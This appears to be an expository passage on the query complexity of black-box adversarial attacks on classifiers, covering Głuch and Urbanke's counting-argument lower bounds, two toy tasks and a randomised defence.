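Convergence proofs give the number of queries that suffice for a particular algorithm. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) studies how many queries any algorithm needs. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the data distribution and the training method, but not the training examples. It submits inputs, sees only the labels the model returns, and must then choose a perturbation for every possible input. It succeeds if these perturbations cause at least half the errors that an attacker with full knowledge could cause.

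The proof resembles the counting argument for the sphere. Suppose any one set of perturbations would work against at most a share $P$ of the classifiers that training might have produced. With $q$ yes-or-no answers, the attacker can choose among at most $2^q$ sets. To succeed with probability $1-\kappa$, it therefore needs

$$q \ge \log_2\frac{1-\kappa}{P}.$$

If $P$ is one in a million and $\kappa$ is 0.01, the bound is 20 queries. Models whose decision boundaries vary more from one training run to the next have a smaller $P$ and need more queries.

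Głuch and Urbanke derived query bounds for two artificial tasks. In the first, the data lie on two parallel lines, and the classifier gives each input the label of the nearest training example. To cause nearly all the possible errors, an attacker needs a number of queries proportional to the number of training examples, because each stretch of the boundary depends only on the examples near it. If the classifier were a straight line, two binary searches would locate it regardless of the number of training examples. In the second task, the data lie on two concentric spheres in $d$ dimensions, and the classifier is a small network with quadratic units. For a simplified model of this network's errors, the lower bound is proportional to $d$, and they expect an attack with about $d^2$ queries to be possible.

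These bounds don't apply to the attacks in the published comparisons. They count the queries an attacker needs before it can attack a model on much of its data without further queries. An attack on a single image can succeed with one query, as QuEry Attack often did with its striped starting patterns, so a lower bound for one image would need assumptions about how rare its successful perturbations are. An attacker who sees scores also gets more than one bit from each query.

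Głuch and Urbanke describe a randomised defence that guarantees a minimum number of queries for any classifier, but the guarantee is weak in high dimension. Ignoring constant factors, the defence can force an attacker to make 100 queries on inputs with 150,528 values only if the perturbations are smaller than about 1/38,800 of the distance between the classes.
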